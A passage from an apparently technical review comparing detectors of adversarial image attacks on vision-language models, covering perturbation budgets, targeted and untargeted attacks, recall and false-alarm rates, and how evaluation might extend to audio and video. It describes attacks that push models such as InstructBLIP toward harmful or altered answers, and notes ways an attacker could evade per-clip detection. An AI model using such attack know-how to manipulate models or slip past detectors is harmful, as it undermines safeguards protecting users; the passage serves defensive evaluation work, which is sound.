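| NEARSIDE | Harmful answers | 32/255; smaller tests at 16/255, 64/255 and no limit | Removed | No | Clean and attacked |
| GeoDetect | Untargeted | 8/255 | Counted | Yes | Clean and attacked |
| VALD | Targeted | 16/255 | Counted | No | Clean only, for the first stage |
| Response profile | Untargeted | About 8/255 or 10/255 | Counted | Yes | Clean and attacked |

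No detector in the table has results for both aims at several budgets. MirrorCheck's test includes both aims, but the attacks are not matched. PIP's test has the best range of budgets, but only for untargeted attacks by someone unaware of the detector. For the response profile, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report some recall figures at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%. This avoids tuning the threshold to each attack, but the network that produces the score was still trained on attacked images.

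Counting failed attacks doesn't always distort a result. Zhang and colleagues tested PIP on 200 Attack-Bard images, which were made without access to the target model, and did not report how many changed InstructBLIP's answers. With the Vicuna-7B version of InstructBLIP, PIP flagged all 200, so it must have flagged every successful attack. With the largest FlanT5 version, it missed four, so the undetected success rate was at most 2%. The false alarms are more of a concern. PIP flagged 8 to 22 of the 200 clean images (4–11%), depending on the model, whereas the Vicuna-7B classifier flagged about 1% of clean COCO images.

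Some of the missing cells would take little work to fill. Kadvil and colleagues already ran VALD at 8/255 and 24/255 to score its captions, so counting the flagged images in those runs would give its recall at two more budgets. Adding untargeted attacks to VALD's test, or targeted ones to PIP's, would require running new attacks but not changing either detector.

All six tests use still images. GeoDetect's test also includes an attack that changes both the image and one token of the accompanying text. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour AUC was 99.67% for this combined attack and 99.65% for the attack on the image alone.

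These results don't carry over directly to audio or video. A budget in pixel values has no direct equivalent in sound, but the same grid could work if the budget limited the change in the waveform. Video also gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate per frame would flag about 26% of clean 30-frame clips if errors on different frames were independent and one flagged frame were enough to flag the clip. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but a tester would still have to measure false alarms per clip and set the threshold from that rate. An attacker could also alter only a few frames, so the grid would need the number of altered frames as another measure of strength.
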